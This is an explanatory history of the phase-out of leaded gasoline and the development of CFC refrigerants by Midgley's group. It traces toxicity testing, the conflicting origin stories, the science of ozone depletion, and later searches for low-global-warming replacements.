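On 23 February 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limiting lead in gasoline to protect health. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* explains that the agency read the Clean Air Act as allowing it to act without irrefutable evidence of harm. This reading reversed the rule Kehoe had offered in 1925. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, but the full appeals court overturned that decision in 1976 and held that the law was precautionary.

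Carmakers had another reason to want unleaded fuel. To meet new pollution limits, they fitted cars with catalytic converters, which use platinum to clean the exhaust, and lead ruins the platinum. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, supported the converter. From the mid-1970s, most new American cars needed unleaded gasoline, regardless of views about lead's effect on children.

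In 1973 the average gallon of American gasoline contained 2.2 grams of lead, and the country was burning about 200,000 tons of lead a year, more than 50 times the amount implied by Midgley's sales estimate. The EPA lowered the limit in stages, reaching 0.1 grams per gallon in January 1986, and Congress's ban on the last leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Europe banned most leaded gasoline in 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Many small airplanes still use leaded fuel.

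In the mid-1970s American children under six averaged 16.5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood, well under Kehoe's limit of 60. By 1996 the average had fallen 78 percent, to 3.6. Manufacturers were also taking lead out of paint and food cans, so the change in gasoline does not explain the whole decline, but blood lead fell in many other countries as they phased out leaded fuel. By the early 1990s American health authorities had lowered the level of concern for children to 10 micrograms, which the average child of the mid-1970s would have exceeded.

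Lead mostly raises the risk of common problems such as heart disease and poor school performance, so researchers can't count its victims individually and have to estimate the toll by comparing groups with more and less exposure. Type Investigations cites a 1985 EPA study which estimated that lead-related heart disease killed up to 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out. The worldwide total is much less precise. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 systematic review, attributes millions of premature deaths to a century of leaded gasoline, along with lost IQ and attention disorders in children, and states that no level of lead is safe.

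## The search for a nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerant

Midgley was working on synthetic rubber when Kettering asked him to find a better refrigerant. Invention & Technology's *Freon* (2010) quotes Kettering as saying that it took "a whole Saturday afternoon" to persuade him that the project mattered. Kettering also sent Lester Keilholtz, Frigidaire's chief engineer, to explain the problem to him.

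McLinden and Huber give four requirements for the refrigerant: a boiling point between 0 and −40 °C, stability, nontoxicity and nonflammability. Stability mattered because a refrigerator circulates the same sealed fluid past hot metal and oil for years, and a fluid that breaks down can corrode or clog the machine. In this search a poisonous compound was unacceptable however well it cooled, whereas the antiknock group had apparently never dropped a compound for being poisonous.

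At least one systematic search for refrigerants preceded General Motors's. McLinden and Huber describe a 1924 search that compared fluids for efficiency and chemical stability and chose dichloroethylene for large machines with centrifugal compressors. Dichloroethylene boils at about 48 °C, far above the range that Midgley's group wanted.

### What was wrong with the existing refrigerants

Ammonia, sulfur dioxide and methyl chloride all boil within the required range and could already keep a cabinet cold, but Frigidaire needed a fluid that was safe to have in a kitchen.

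| Refrigerant | Boiling point | Fire | Poison | Smell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia | −33 °C | Burns when it makes up 15 to 25% of the air | About 2,000 parts per million kills half of exposed rats | Pungent |
| Sulfur dioxide | −10 °C | Does not burn | Modern workplace limit is 2 parts per million | Pungent |
| Methyl chloride | −24 °C | Burns, and can explode when mixed with air | Toxic | Faint and not unpleasant |

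The figures for ammonia's flammability and toxicity come from *Refrigerant Safety* (1994), an article in the *ASHRAE Journal*, a magazine for refrigeration engineers. In *Refrigerant and Process of Making the Same*, an early patent for a rival fluid, Crawford raised a further objection, that ammonia, sulfur dioxide and ethyl chloride corroded the pipes.

Some engineers thought the smell of sulfur dioxide made it acceptable. They called it "self warning" because people notice it at concentrations well below dangerous levels and can leave the room. This argument is reasonable for a factory with trained workers, but less so for a home with a baby or a sick person. Methyl chloride gave hardly any warning, so manufacturers later added a foul-smelling compound to make leaks noticeable.

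Another way to reduce the danger was to keep the machinery away from people. According to Phillips's *Du Pont Introduces Freon*, the first home refrigerator sold in the United States, in 1913, used sulfur dioxide and had its compressor in the cellar, with tubes running up to an icebox in the kitchen. This arrangement only worked in homes with a cellar.

### The Cleveland hospital fire

Histories of Freon often connect it with a deadly accident. Invention & Technology states that a methyl chloride leak in 1929 caused an explosion that killed more than 100 people in a Cleveland hospital, and EBSCO's *Midgley Introduces Dichlorodifluoromethane as a Refrigerant Gas* also describes a disastrous methyl chloride explosion there. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the writer Bill Bryson, who blames a leaking refrigerator for more than 100 deaths.

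Burning X-ray film caused the Cleveland Clinic disaster of 15 May 1929. The film, made of a highly flammable plastic called nitrocellulose, caught fire in the clinic's basement. The Encyclopedia of Cleveland History's *Cleveland Clinic Disaster* counts 123 dead, including 80 patients and visitors, and says that the film gave off poisonous gases, mainly phosgene. Wikipedia's *Cleveland Clinic fire of 1929* instead attributes most of the deaths to carbon monoxide and nitric oxide.

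Accounts also differ on what heated the film, though none of the three cited here blames a refrigerator. The Encyclopedia of Cleveland History blames an unguarded 100-watt light bulb. Cleveland Clinic's *Grief Would Be Defeat* describes a leak in a high-pressure steam line, in a storeroom with more than 4,000 envelopes of film. Cleveland Historical's *The Cleveland Clinic X-Ray Fire of 1929* also blames steam and puts the amount of film at three to four tons.

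The fire probably came too late to start the search anyway, since the better evidence dates Midgley's work to 1928. General Motors had enough reason to search without it, because methyl chloride leaks from refrigerators caused a series of deaths during the 1920s, according to NOAA, the US atmospheric agency.

### From the periodic table to fluorine

Midgley, Henne and McNary narrowed the candidates by element instead of going through known fluids one by one. They kept only carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, sulfur, hydrogen, fluorine, chlorine and bromine. The other elements were unsuitable. Nickel carbonyl, for example, is unusually volatile for a metal compound, but it boils at 43 °C, which is too warm. The noble gases boil at temperatures that are too low; even radon, the heaviest known at the time, boils at −62 °C. Among the other nonmetals, arsenic combines with hydrogen to form arsine, a deadly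 gas, and silicon combines with hydrogen to form silane, which can catch fire on contact with air.

The group then looked for patterns among the compounds of these elements. Flammability tended to fall from left to right across the periodic table. Among the simplest hydrogen compounds of the second row, methane (carbon) burns easily, ammonia (nitrogen) burns with difficulty, and water (oxygen) and hydrogen fluoride do not burn. Toxicity tended to fall from the bottom of a column to the top. In the oxygen column, hydrogen selenide is extremely poisonous, hydrogen sulfide is somewhat less so, and water is safe to drink.

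Fluorine is at the top of the rightmost column that remained, so both trends pointed to it. But some of its simplest compounds were clear exceptions to the toxicity trend. Hydrogen fluoride dissolves glass and injures the lungs, and Kettering said fluorine had a bad reputation "even to a high school chemist". The group hoped that the bond between carbon and fluorine, which seemed unusually stable, would let a molecule pass through the body without releasing its fluorine. This was only a plausible guess, so somebody had to make such a compound and test it on an animal.

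Of the eight elements, only nitrogen had also suppressed knock in Midgley's earlier pegboard search, and not in every compound. Phosphorus, arsenic, antimony, selenium, tellurium, iodine, tin and lead had all suppressed knock, but none of them was among the eight. The antiknock effect had increased toward the bottom of the periodic table, where compounds also tend to be more poisonous.

If Midgley had used toxicity as a guide in 1921, he would therefore have had a reason to distrust each step from lighter elements to heavier ones. The comparison is limited, though, because tin and lead dropped out of the refrigerant search for being metals, before anyone had to consider whether they were poisonous, and because the toxicity trend is only rough. Midgley also hardly needed the trend to know that lead was poisonous.

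### Chlorine and fluorine on a methane molecule

Methane, CH4, has four hydrogen atoms around one carbon atom. Replacing some or all of them with chlorine or fluorine gives 14 more compounds. The table shows modern values for the boiling points of all 15 in °C.

| Hydrogen atoms left | No fluorine | 1 fluorine | 2 fluorine | 3 fluorine | 4 fluorine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | CH4: −161 | | | | |
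| 3 | CH3Cl: −24 | CH3F: −78 | | | |
| 2 | CH2Cl2: 40 | CH2ClF: −9 | CH2F2: −52 | | |
| 1 | CHCl3: 61 | CHCl2F: 9 | CHClF2: −41 | CHF3: −82 | |
| 0 | CCl4: 77 | CCl3F: 24 | CCl2F2: −30 | CClF3: −81 | CF4: −128 |

Moving one place to the right along a row replaces a chlorine atom with a fluorine atom, which lowers the boiling point by 40 to 55 °C. The steps in the bottom row are so even that its two ends are enough to estimate the compounds between them. If n is the number of fluorine atoms,

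boiling point ≈ 77 − 51n

For n = 2, this gives −25 °C, close to the true value of about −30 °C. A chemist could therefore predict, before making any dichlorodifluoromethane (CCl2F2), that it would boil in the required range.

Flammability depends mainly on how much hydrogen is left in the molecule, because hydrogen can burn, while carbon bonded to chlorine or fluorine adds little fuel. *Refrigerant Safety* gives dichlorodifluoromethane a slightly negative heat of combustion, so burning it would absorb heat overall. Fluorine also reduces toxicity more than chlorine does. In 1937 Henne reported that guinea pigs had breathed air containing 20 percent difluoromethane (CH2F2) for hours without ill effects, while 2 percent dichloromethane (CH2Cl2) killed them in two hours.

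Only three of the 15 compounds boil between 0 and −40 °C. One is methyl chloride (CH3Cl), which General Motors wanted to replace. Another, CH2ClF, has two hydrogen atoms and only one fluorine, so both of the group's trends made it a worse prospect than the third, dichlorodifluoromethane (CCl2F2). CCl2F2 has no hydrogen, and it is the only compound in the bottom row with a suitable boiling point. Chlorodifluoromethane (CHClF2) missed the range by less than a degree, but manufacturers began producing it in 1936, and it also became a major refrigerant.

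The name R-12 encodes the formula. The last digit is the number of fluorine atoms, and the digit before it is the number of hydrogen atoms plus one. A third digit, the number of carbon atoms minus one, disappears when it is zero. Chlorine takes the remaining places, which NOAA expresses as

Cl = 2(C + 1) − H − F

For R-12, C = 1, H = 0 and F = 2, so the molecule has two chlorine atoms. *Refrigerant Safety* says chemists introduced this shorthand to help them search the organic fluorides systematically.

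A wrong boiling point in a reference source may have helped to start this line of research. According to EBSCO, Henne and McNary read that carbon tetrafluoride, CF4, boiled at −15 °C, which would have made it a promising refrigerant. It actually boils at about −128 °C. EBSCO makes a similar mistake itself, listing R-12's boiling point as −5.6 °C, while Western Oregon University gives −29.8 °C. Somebody probably dropped a minus sign, because −5.6 °C is 22 °F and R-12 boils at about −22 °F.

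The correction changed which compound looked best. If CF4 boiled at −15 °C, the same even-step estimate would put CCl2F2, the compound halfway between CF4 and carbon tetrachloride, at about 31 °C, which is much too warm. With the correct figure, CF4 was useless and CCl2F2 was about right. The error had given the chemists a reason to look at carbon-fluorine compounds, but they needed the correct boiling point to choose among them.

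### The guinea pigs and the wet antimony trifluoride

Frédéric Swarts, a Belgian chemist, had already worked out how to exchange chlorine for fluorine. The chemists used his method, which treats carbon tetrachloride, then a common dry-cleaning solvent, with antimony trifluoride:

3 CCl4 + 2 SbF3 → 3 CCl2F2 + 2 SbCl3

They made a few grams of R-12 and put it in a closed chamber with a guinea pig. The animal breathed and moved normally. A second batch, made from another bottle of antimony trifluoride, killed a guinea pig almost at once.

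The poison came from an impurity in Midgley's antimony trifluoride. He had obtained several bottles, which he later described as probably the entire American supply. *Refrigerant Safety* says that four of the five contained water, which caused phosgene, a lung poison used in the First World War, to form during the reaction. According to EBSCO, a simple washing procedure removed the phosgene from the product.

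If the chemists picked the first bottle at random, they had a one-in-five chance of getting the dry one. *Refrigerant Safety* suggests that a different choice might have delayed the discovery for years. That is plausible because the group already suspected that fluorine compounds were poisonous, and a dead animal would have seemed to confirm it. They investigated the second guinea pig's death only because the first had lived. The antiknock group had wrongly dismissed diphenylamine after a single test, and the refrigerant search had no safeguard against the same kind of error.

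But the story comes from Midgley, and its details vary. *CFC development* (Hamilton, 1997), an online discussion post that lists Midgley's articles on the subject, describes a rabbit in the chamber. The chemistry is sound, but the reported number of bottles may not be reliable.

### Toxicity tests before the product went on sale

Midgley also asked the US Bureau of Mines to investigate R-12. The bureau's report appeared in May 1930, about seven months before production began. With TEL, the company did not sign its agreement with the bureau until seven months after the first public sale.

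*RI 3013 Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane* (Sayers, Yant and colleagues, 1930) explained that the toxicity of R-12 mattered because the compound might go into household refrigerators and air conditioning for public buildings, so large numbers of people could breathe its vapor. The public had never before faced such exposure to an organic fluorine compound. The developers had given health and explosion hazards "primary attention", and they selected R-12 for commercial use based on the bureau's results and a preliminary study at another laboratory.

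When the bureau published its study, its staff were still working out which combinations of concentration and exposure time would kill animals, and how people responded to concentrations in the safe range. Robert Kehoe and Emery Hayhurst, two of the study's outside advisers, had both defended leaded gasoline while working for Ethyl. Frigidaire also cooperated in the research. These connections are a reason to check the result against other evidence.

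Other laboratories also tested the new refrigerants. *Fluorocarbon Toxicity*, a review in a cosmetic chemists' journal, explains that researchers designed the first tests around the short exposure to a fairly high concentration that a householder, repairman or firefighter might experience. Underwriters' Laboratories, an American product-testing organization, put groups of 12 guinea pigs into different concentrations of a gas. The staff removed the animals three at a time, if they were still alive, after five minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and two hours. They then watched the animals or examined their organs over the next two to ten days.

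This was a good way to test whether a leak would poison somebody in the room, and R-12 did extremely well. Yant (1932) called its toxicity "remarkably low" in *RI 3185 Toxicity Of Dichlorotetrafluoroethane*, a bureau report on a related compound. Later data support this. *Refrigerant Safety* reports that the concentration that kills half of a group of rats in four hours is about 760,000 parts per million for R-12, or 76 percent of the air, compared with 2,000 parts per million for ammonia.

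*Refrigerant Safety* also lists the highest concentrations from which a person could escape within 30 minutes without lasting harm. The limit is 500 parts per million for ammonia and 50,000 for R-12. In a closed kitchen of 30 cubic meters, ammonia would reach its limit with about 11 grams in the air, and R-12 with about 7.5 kilograms.

In 1939 the American refrigeration standard adopted the same kind of test. It began sorting refrigerants into groups, partly by whether a 2.5 percent concentration killed or seriously injured guinea pigs within two hours. Neither the standard nor the earlier animal tests addressed what happened to the gas after it escaped outdoors.

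### The candle

Midgley announced the new refrigerants at a meeting of the American Chemical Society in Atlanta in April 1930. According to Invention & Technology, he lit a candle on the stage, poured some R-12 into a bowl and heated it until it boiled. He then inhaled a lungful of the vapor and gently exhaled toward the candle, which went out. EBSCO places the demonstration at the Perkin Medal ceremony in 1937 instead. He may have done it both times.

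The demonstration showed that one breath of R-12 would not immediately harm a healthy man and that the vapor did not catch fire at a candle flame. It could not show the effects of breathing the gas every day, and carbon dioxide would put out a candle too. *Invention & Technology* therefore gives the demonstration too much credit when it claims that nobody in the audience could still argue that Freon was poisonous or flammable. The animal tests were much better evidence. *Refrigerant Safety* says the demonstration would clearly violate safe handling practice today.

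### How much of the story is true

According to the usual version, Midgley solved the problem in three days. Chemistry World's *Which chemist's work has touched the most lives?* repeats this claim, and Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ4. CFCs Are Invented* contrasts the three days with the six years he spent on engine knock. Phillips notes that most histories paraphrase or quote Midgley's own 1937 account, so their agreement may rest on a single source. The subtitle of Giunta's (2006) *Thomas Midgley, Jr., and the invention of chlorofluorocarbon refrigerants*, "It ain't necessarily so", also suggests doubt about the usual version.

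Three days might be enough to search a library, plot some boiling points, make a few grams of one compound and expose one guinea pig to it, if the ingredients were at hand, but not to establish that a gas is safe for millions of homes. Kettering's account also suggests a slower search. He recalled Midgley joking about the slide rules and pencil shavings that "take the place of tea leaves and crystal balls" for a scientific fortune teller, and said that one compound was chosen only after this had gone on "for a long time". Both men may have been right, if Midgley was counting only the time to the first successful animal test.

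Accounts also disagree about which compound came first. According to EBSCO and *Refrigerant Safety*, it was R-12. McLinden and Huber report that the group first picked out dichlorofluoromethane (CHCl2F, or R-21), made a small amount and found that it had low toxicity before investigating related compounds. R-21 boils at 9 °C, just above the specified range, so the group would have had a good reason to keep looking.

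The date of the work is uncertain as well:

- *Refrigerant Safety* says Midgley received the task in 1926.
- Invention & Technology has him starting in the fall of 1928, in laboratories at Ohio State University, and NOAA also gives 1928.
- EBSCO has Keilholtz visiting him in early 1930.

The last date is hard to believe because it leaves only about four months for the work that followed. By May 1930 the Bureau of Mines had completed enough animal work for a 17-page report, another laboratory had done a preliminary study, and the developers had used both to choose R-12. Midgley, Henne and McNary had also applied for a patent on 5 April, according to ASHRAE's *Air Conditioning and Refrigerating Patents*. Hamilton says the mistake could have arisen because Midgley's articles do not make the date obvious and people combine the three days with the publication of his first paper on the subject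 in 1930. That paper could have appeared a year or more after the discovery. The fall of 1928 fits the evidence better, though it does not rule out an earlier start.

The story of the wrong boiling point also comes from Midgley. Hamilton traces it to a 1938 article, "Man-Made Molecules", in which Midgley said that the group predicted the correct boiling point of carbon tetrafluoride and that later work confirmed it. In EBSCO's version, the chemists found the error by checking other articles. Looking it up seems more likely within three days, but the chemists could certainly have predicted the value from the regular steps in the table.

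R-12, or dichlorodifluoromethane, was known before Midgley worked on it. NOAA says that Midgley first synthesized CFCs in 1928, but McLinden and Huber found a 1907 report of R-12 in the chemical literature. They found no other mention of it before Midgley and Henne published in 1930, and they think Midgley did not know about the 1907 report. He did know Swarts's work on similar compounds. As with TEL, the Dayton researchers discovered a use for an existing compound, and General Motors patented the use.

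## Atmospheric lifetime, absent from the first refrigerant search and added to later ones

R-12 easily met General Motors' requirement for stability inside a refrigerator. But refrigerators leak and owners scrap them, so much of the gas eventually escapes outdoors. Its stability is a drawback there, because it stays in the air for decades and can drift up to the ozone layer. The specification did not limit how long the gas could last outside the machine.

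### How R-12 reaches the ozone layer

Three processes remove many gases from the lower atmosphere. Rain washes out gases that dissolve, sunlight breaks up gases that absorb it, and hydroxyl (OH), a very reactive fragment of a water molecule, pulls hydrogen atoms off others. None of them does much to R-12:

- R-12 barely dissolves in water and reacts with it extremely slowly.
- R-12 absorbs only short-wavelength ultraviolet light, which oxygen and ozone block before it gets near the ground.
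- R-12 has no hydrogen atoms, and pulling off a chlorine atom instead would take too much energy.

Removal rates add up, so the atmospheric lifetime τ is given by

1/τ = 1/τ(rain) + 1/τ(sunlight) + 1/τ(hydroxyl)

where each term on the right uses the lifetime the gas would have if that process acted alone. One fast process is enough to make a gas short-lived, and R-12 has none near the ground.

The gas therefore lasts until it drifts into the stratosphere. Between about 20 and 40 kilometers up, sunlight still contains the ultraviolet that R-12 absorbs. The light splits off a chlorine atom, which destroys ozone (O3) in two steps:

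Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

Together, the two reactions turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. They also regenerate the chlorine atom, which therefore acts as a catalyst and can repeat the cycle many times. Methane can interrupt the cycle by turning the chlorine into hydrogen chloride. But at the reaction rates known in 1974, a chlorine atom was roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as likely to react with ozone as with methane. Hydroxyl could also later release the chlorine from the hydrogen chloride.

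Sunlight breaks up R-12 much faster at high altitude. At 30 kilometers, it breaks up about 3 in every 100 million molecules each second, so the average molecule would survive there for about a year. At 20 kilometers, it would survive about a hundred times as long. Most of the atmosphere lies below 20 kilometers, so the gas as a whole lasts much longer than a year.

### What a chemist could have tested in 1930

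Midgley's group had good reason to suspect that R-12 would persist. They had required a stable compound, and they were counting on the carbon-fluorine bond to stay intact inside an animal's body. They could easily have asked what would break the compound down outdoors.

They could also have sealed the gas in a tube with warm water for a few months and measured how much acid formed. Chemical companies later ran this test on possible replacements for CFCs. McLinden collected the results around 1989 in *Physical Properties of Alternatives to the Fully Halogenated Chlorofluorocarbons*, part of a study of what the new compounds would do in the environment. Water would destroy half of a sample of methyl chloroform, a solvent, in about a year. For R-22 (CHClF2), the half-life was 191 years, and McLinden expected a century or more for the other seven compounds he considered.

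These tests were crude. Du Pont found that R-123, another candidate, reacted with water about 4.3 times as fast as R-22, while Allied, a rival manufacturer, found that it formed acid 0.38 times as fast. The results differ by a factor of 11, though the companies ran their tests at different temperatures. A chemist in 1930 would have had less sensitive equipment and might have found no acid at all. That would still have been useful, because the important distinction was between compounds that last about a year and those that last for generations.

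The water test would not have led the group to a better refrigerant, though. R-22 has one hydrogen atom, which hydroxyl can attack, so it lasts a much shorter time in the air than R-12, but in warm water both compounds would have appeared almost completely stable. Atmospheric chemists worked out hydroxyl's role in the lower atmosphere only around 1970, so nobody in 1930 could have known that one hydrogen atom made so much difference.

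The ozone loss was much harder to foresee. In 1930 the British physicist Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how sunlight makes and destroys ozone, and it involved only oxygen. Nobody had yet described how traces of another gas could catalyze the destruction of ozone in the upper atmosphere.

Without that mechanism, persistence alone would not have looked alarming. By the early 1970s, after four decades of production, the air contained about one part of R-12 in 10 billion. American authorities later lowered the half-hour escape limit for R-12 to 15,000 parts per million, which is still 150 million times that concentration. A chemist who had predicted the buildup in 1930 and compared it with the toxicity tests would have found an enormous margin of safety.

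Persistence could still have served as a warning. If people discover a problem with a gas that breaks down in a week, they can stop using it and it will soon be gone. A gas that lasts a century would remain, so its makers need much more confidence beforehand that no such problem exists. A chemist could have made this argument in 1930 without knowing anything about ozone. But a strict limit on persistence would have ruled out R-12 and left households with refrigerants known to poison people or catch fire, all to protect against a danger nobody could yet identify.

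### Lovelock's measurements

By the early 1970s, scientists could measure how long CFCs lasted. James Lovelock, a British scientist, wanted to know whether the summer haze over the English countryside came from industry. According to *The Discovery of Global Warming*, he chose to track CFCs because they were stable and came only from human industry, so finding them in the haze would indicate industrial pollution. He first needed to know the concentration of CFCs in clean air far out at sea.

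Lovelock's application for a government grant failed. In an interview with Web of Stories, he recalled a reviewer's objection that every schoolboy knew CFCs were among the most inert compounds known, and that nobody could measure them at the parts-per-trillion level. Officials at the funding agency let him travel on the research ship *Shackleton* anyway, with an instrument he had made at home. He was recalling this long afterward, so the wording may not be exact, but the objection fits the other evidence that chemists considered the stability of CFCs common knowledge.

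In 1973 Lovelock and his colleagues reported that nearly all the R-11 (CCl3F, a related CFC used in aerosol cans) and R-12 ever produced was still in the atmosphere. McLinden and Huber recount that Lovelock's group was interested in the gases as tracers for the movement of air, for which a long lifetime is an advantage. The group wrote that the compounds presented "no conceivable hazard". *The Discovery of Global Warming* suggests that Lovelock wrote this partly to avoid stirring up environmentalists. But the group also wrote in the same paper that R-11 "does not disturb the environment", so he probably believed it.

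His finding showed that CFCs lasted a long time but could not show how long. The air then held about five years' worth of CFC production at the current rate. If production had grown steadily, the share already lost would be

share lost = 5 ÷ τ

with τ in years. A lifetime of 40 years would mean a loss of about 13 percent, and a lifetime of 150 years a loss of about 3 percent. Either result counts as "nearly all" still being there, and uncertainty in the production records made it hard to tell them apart.

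Lovelock knew far more about the persistence of CFCs than anyone could have known in 1930, and he still considered them harmless. That makes it hard to blame Midgley's group for not predicting ozone loss. But neither he nor the group had investigated where the gas would finally go, which was an obvious question given Lovelock's data.

### Molina and Rowland's hypothesis

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, took up that question. They went through the ways the lower atmosphere might remove CFCs and found none fast enough. In 1974 they concluded that the gases broke down mainly under ultraviolet light in the stratosphere, releasing chlorine that would destroy ozone in a catalytic cycle. Other scientists had already described a similar cycle involving nitrogen oxides.

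From the chemistry and the speed at which air mixes upward, Molina and Rowland calculated lifetimes of 40 to 150 years for R-11 and R-12. If emissions stay constant at E tonnes a year, the amount in the air rises until the atmosphere destroys as much each year as people release:

amount in the air = E × τ

The air already held five years' worth of emissions. Because the gases had a lifetime of 40 to 150 years, the air would eventually hold 40 to 150 years' worth, or 8 to 30 times as much. Molina and Rowland gave the range as 10 to 30 times, assuming no further growth in production, which in the United States had been rising by 8.7 percent a year.

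They also warned that ozone loss would keep getting worse for a while after people cut emissions, because CFCs released at the ground take years to reach the altitudes where they break up. Even if all emissions stopped, the amount in the air would take 28 to 104 years to fall by half.

Lovelock measured CFCs in the stratosphere in 1974. He writes in *Significant scientific contributions by James Lovelock* that their concentration fell with altitude, as the theory required. This supported the claim that sunlight was destroying CFCs there, but did not show that ozone was disappearing.

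The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978. In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued production at 1977 levels would eventually reduce the world's ozone by 5 to 7 percent. McLinden and Huber write that the public then lost interest, while refrigerator makers kept using CFCs.

A correct mechanism and the long lifetime of CFCs were enough to identify the danger to ozone in 1974, but not to predict where the loss would be greatest. Scientists expected it to be high over the tropics, but in 1985 British researchers reported a severe springtime loss over Antarctica, the ozone hole. Balloon measurements the following year showed that the cause was reactions on icy polar clouds, driven by chlorine from CFCs. Molina and Rowland had calculated only reactions between gases, and had noted that almost nothing was known about how chlorine behaved on particles.

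### The search of 1987

In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that originally cut production of five common CFCs by half and later phased them out. Refrigerator and air-conditioner makers needed replacements. One manufacturer had identified R-134a (CF3CH2F) and R-123 (CF3CHCl2) as possible substitutes ten years earlier. In *Quest for Alternatives*, McLinden and Didion (1987) checked whether anything better existed.

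They still ranked stability inside the machine first, since no other property matters if the fluid breaks down in use. Health, safety and the environment came next. A refrigerant was now supposed to be nonflammable and nontoxic, and also to not contribute to ozone loss, smog or greenhouse warming.

McLinden and Didion applied simple temperature limits to a list of 860 industrial chemicals and found 51 candidates. All but two consisted entirely of the eight elements that Midgley's group had kept. This was good evidence for the group's initial choice of elements, which form most of the compounds that boil at suitable temperatures. The environmental criteria mainly changed which combinations of those elements looked best.

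To choose among these combinations, McLinden and Didion drew triangular diagrams of the compounds that chlorine and fluorine can form from methane and ethane. The hydrocarbon was at the top, and compounds further down had more of their hydrogen replaced. They then marked off the areas to avoid:

- Compounds with a lot of hydrogen burn.
- Compounds with a lot of chlorine tend to be toxic.
- Compounds with little or no hydrogen last a long time in the air.

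R-12 has no hydrogen, so it was firmly in the long-lived area. The acceptable compounds were in the middle, with enough hydrogen for hydroxyl to attack but too little to burn easily. McLinden and Didion concluded in a related paper, *Search for Alternative Refrigerants*, that the broad family that includes CFCs still held the most promising replacements.

They used atmospheric lifetime as a proxy for two kinds of harm. Ozone depletion potential (ODP) is the ozone loss caused by a kilogram of a compound, divided by the loss caused by a kilogram of R-11. Global warming potential (GWP) is the equivalent ratio for warming, with carbon dioxide as the reference. Lifetime is a reasonable guide to both, but it can mislead. For example, R-134a has an ODP of zero however long it lasts, because it contains no chlorine or bromine.

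The search supported R-134a as a replacement for R-12 in car air conditioners, and R-123 as a replacement for R-11 in some large cooling machines. Chemists had known about both compounds for decades. R-134a had appeared in the chemical literature in 1936, and R-123 was in a 1944 survey of 91 possible refrigerants, along with R-32 and R-125, which manufacturers now use widely. But there was little reason to switch while R-12 was cheap, safe to breathe and apparently harmless outdoors.

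Du Pont ran its own accelerated search. According to ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*, its researchers filed 20 patents on hydrofluorocarbon refrigerants by the end of 1989. Hydrofluorocarbons contain hydrogen, fluorine and carbon but no chlorine. Compounds such as R-22, which contain both hydrogen and chlorine, were later phased out. That left R-134a and R-125 as the only suitable pure fluids in McLinden and Didion's diagrams that were nonflammable, low in toxicity and harmless to ozone.

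### Global warming potential becomes a limit

R-134a solved the ozone problem and greatly reduced the warming problem. Its global warming potential (GWP) is about 1,300, compared with 10,200 for R-12. People in the industry considered this low enough at the time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change formally introduced GWP only in 1990, and McLinden and Huber point out that a 1998 review of alternatives to HFCs did not mention GWP.

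GWP depends on how strongly a gas absorbs infrared radiation, a, and on its lifetime, τ. Over 100 years, the warming from one kilogram is proportional to

a × τ × (1 − e^(−100/τ))

If two gases absorb equally strongly, one with an atmospheric lifetime of 100 years causes about 63 times as much warming over a century as one with a lifetime of one year. Chemists can't easily make a fluorine compound absorb less, because carbon-fluorine bonds absorb strongly at wavelengths where radiation would otherwise escape to space. Shortening the compound's lifetime is therefore the most practical way to lower its global warming potential (GWP).

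HFC use kept growing, and without controls it would have added an estimated 0.28 to 0.52 °C of warming by 2100. In the Kigali Amendment of 2016, the countries in the Montreal Protocol agreed to cut HFCs by up to 85 percent, which would limit the added warming to about 0.06 °C. Calm and Didion, in *Trade-offs in refrigerant selections*, had warned that regulating chemicals for one problem at a time makes later problems harder to solve. The HFC transition was a fair example, because manufacturers redesigned equipment and lubricants for fluids they would later have to replace.

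Their next choice was the hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which have a double bond between two carbon atoms. Hydroxyl attacks this bond readily, so HFOs break down quickly in air. McLinden and Didion had dismissed the class in 1987 because the same bond made the compounds less stable. The best-known HFO, R-1234yf, proved stable enough for car air conditioners. Albert Henne, who had helped to find R-12, reported making R-1234yf in 1946 for a study of the distances between atoms.

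### Filtering 60 million structures

By 2012 manufacturers were already promoting HFOs, and McLinden's group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) again investigated whether these were the best available fluids, searching the PubChem database twice. *Limited options for low-global-warming-potential refrigerants* (McLinden, Brown and colleagues, 2017) gives the number of compounds left after each step.

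| Filter | First screening | Second screening |
|---|---|---|
| All structures | More than 60 million | More than 60 million |
| Small molecules made from the eight elements | 56,203, with up to 15 atoms | 184,000, with up to 18 atoms |
| Limit on GWP | 52,565, below 200 | Below 1,000, applied with the next temperature limit |
| Automated checks for toxicity and flammability | 20,277 | Not used |
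| Critical temperature below 550 K | 1,234, after also removing unstable compounds | 1,728 |
| Narrower range of critical temperature | 62, from 300 to 400 K | 138, from 320 to 420 K |
| Closer review of toxicity, stability and performance | About a dozen | 27 |

In an interview for STLE's *The search for low-global-warming refrigerants*, McLinden explained that large molecules boil at too high a temperature and absorb too little heat when they evaporate. McLinden's group kept chlorine and bromine in its search, although they can damage ozone, because a compound that breaks down near the ground might release almost none of its chlorine in the stratosphere.

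The first screening's GWP limit removed only about 6 percent of the molecules, because most small molecules react quickly in air. R-12 was therefore unusual in lasting so long. Midgley's group was drawn toward such compounds because it needed a refrigerant that would neither burn nor break down in a machine.

The automated checks then removed 61 percent of the remaining compounds. The group later worried that filters like these had thrown out promising compounds too early, so it dropped both checks from the second screening. It also tested EPA software for estimating toxicity, but the software rated perfluoroisobutene, an extremely poisonous gas, as less lethal than R-134a.

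The group estimated critical temperatures from molecular structure using software that included a support vector machine, a machine-learning method that finds a pattern in known examples and applies it to new ones. A second estimation method, which the group used to simulate most of the lesser-known fluids, had a typical error of 4.3 percent in critical temperature. When the researchers changed the critical temperature of three test fluids by 2 percent, the calculated cooling capacity changed by 15 to 17 percent. They set loose limits to allow for such errors. The GWP estimates were typically off by a factor of three, but this mattered less because so many compounds were far below the limit.

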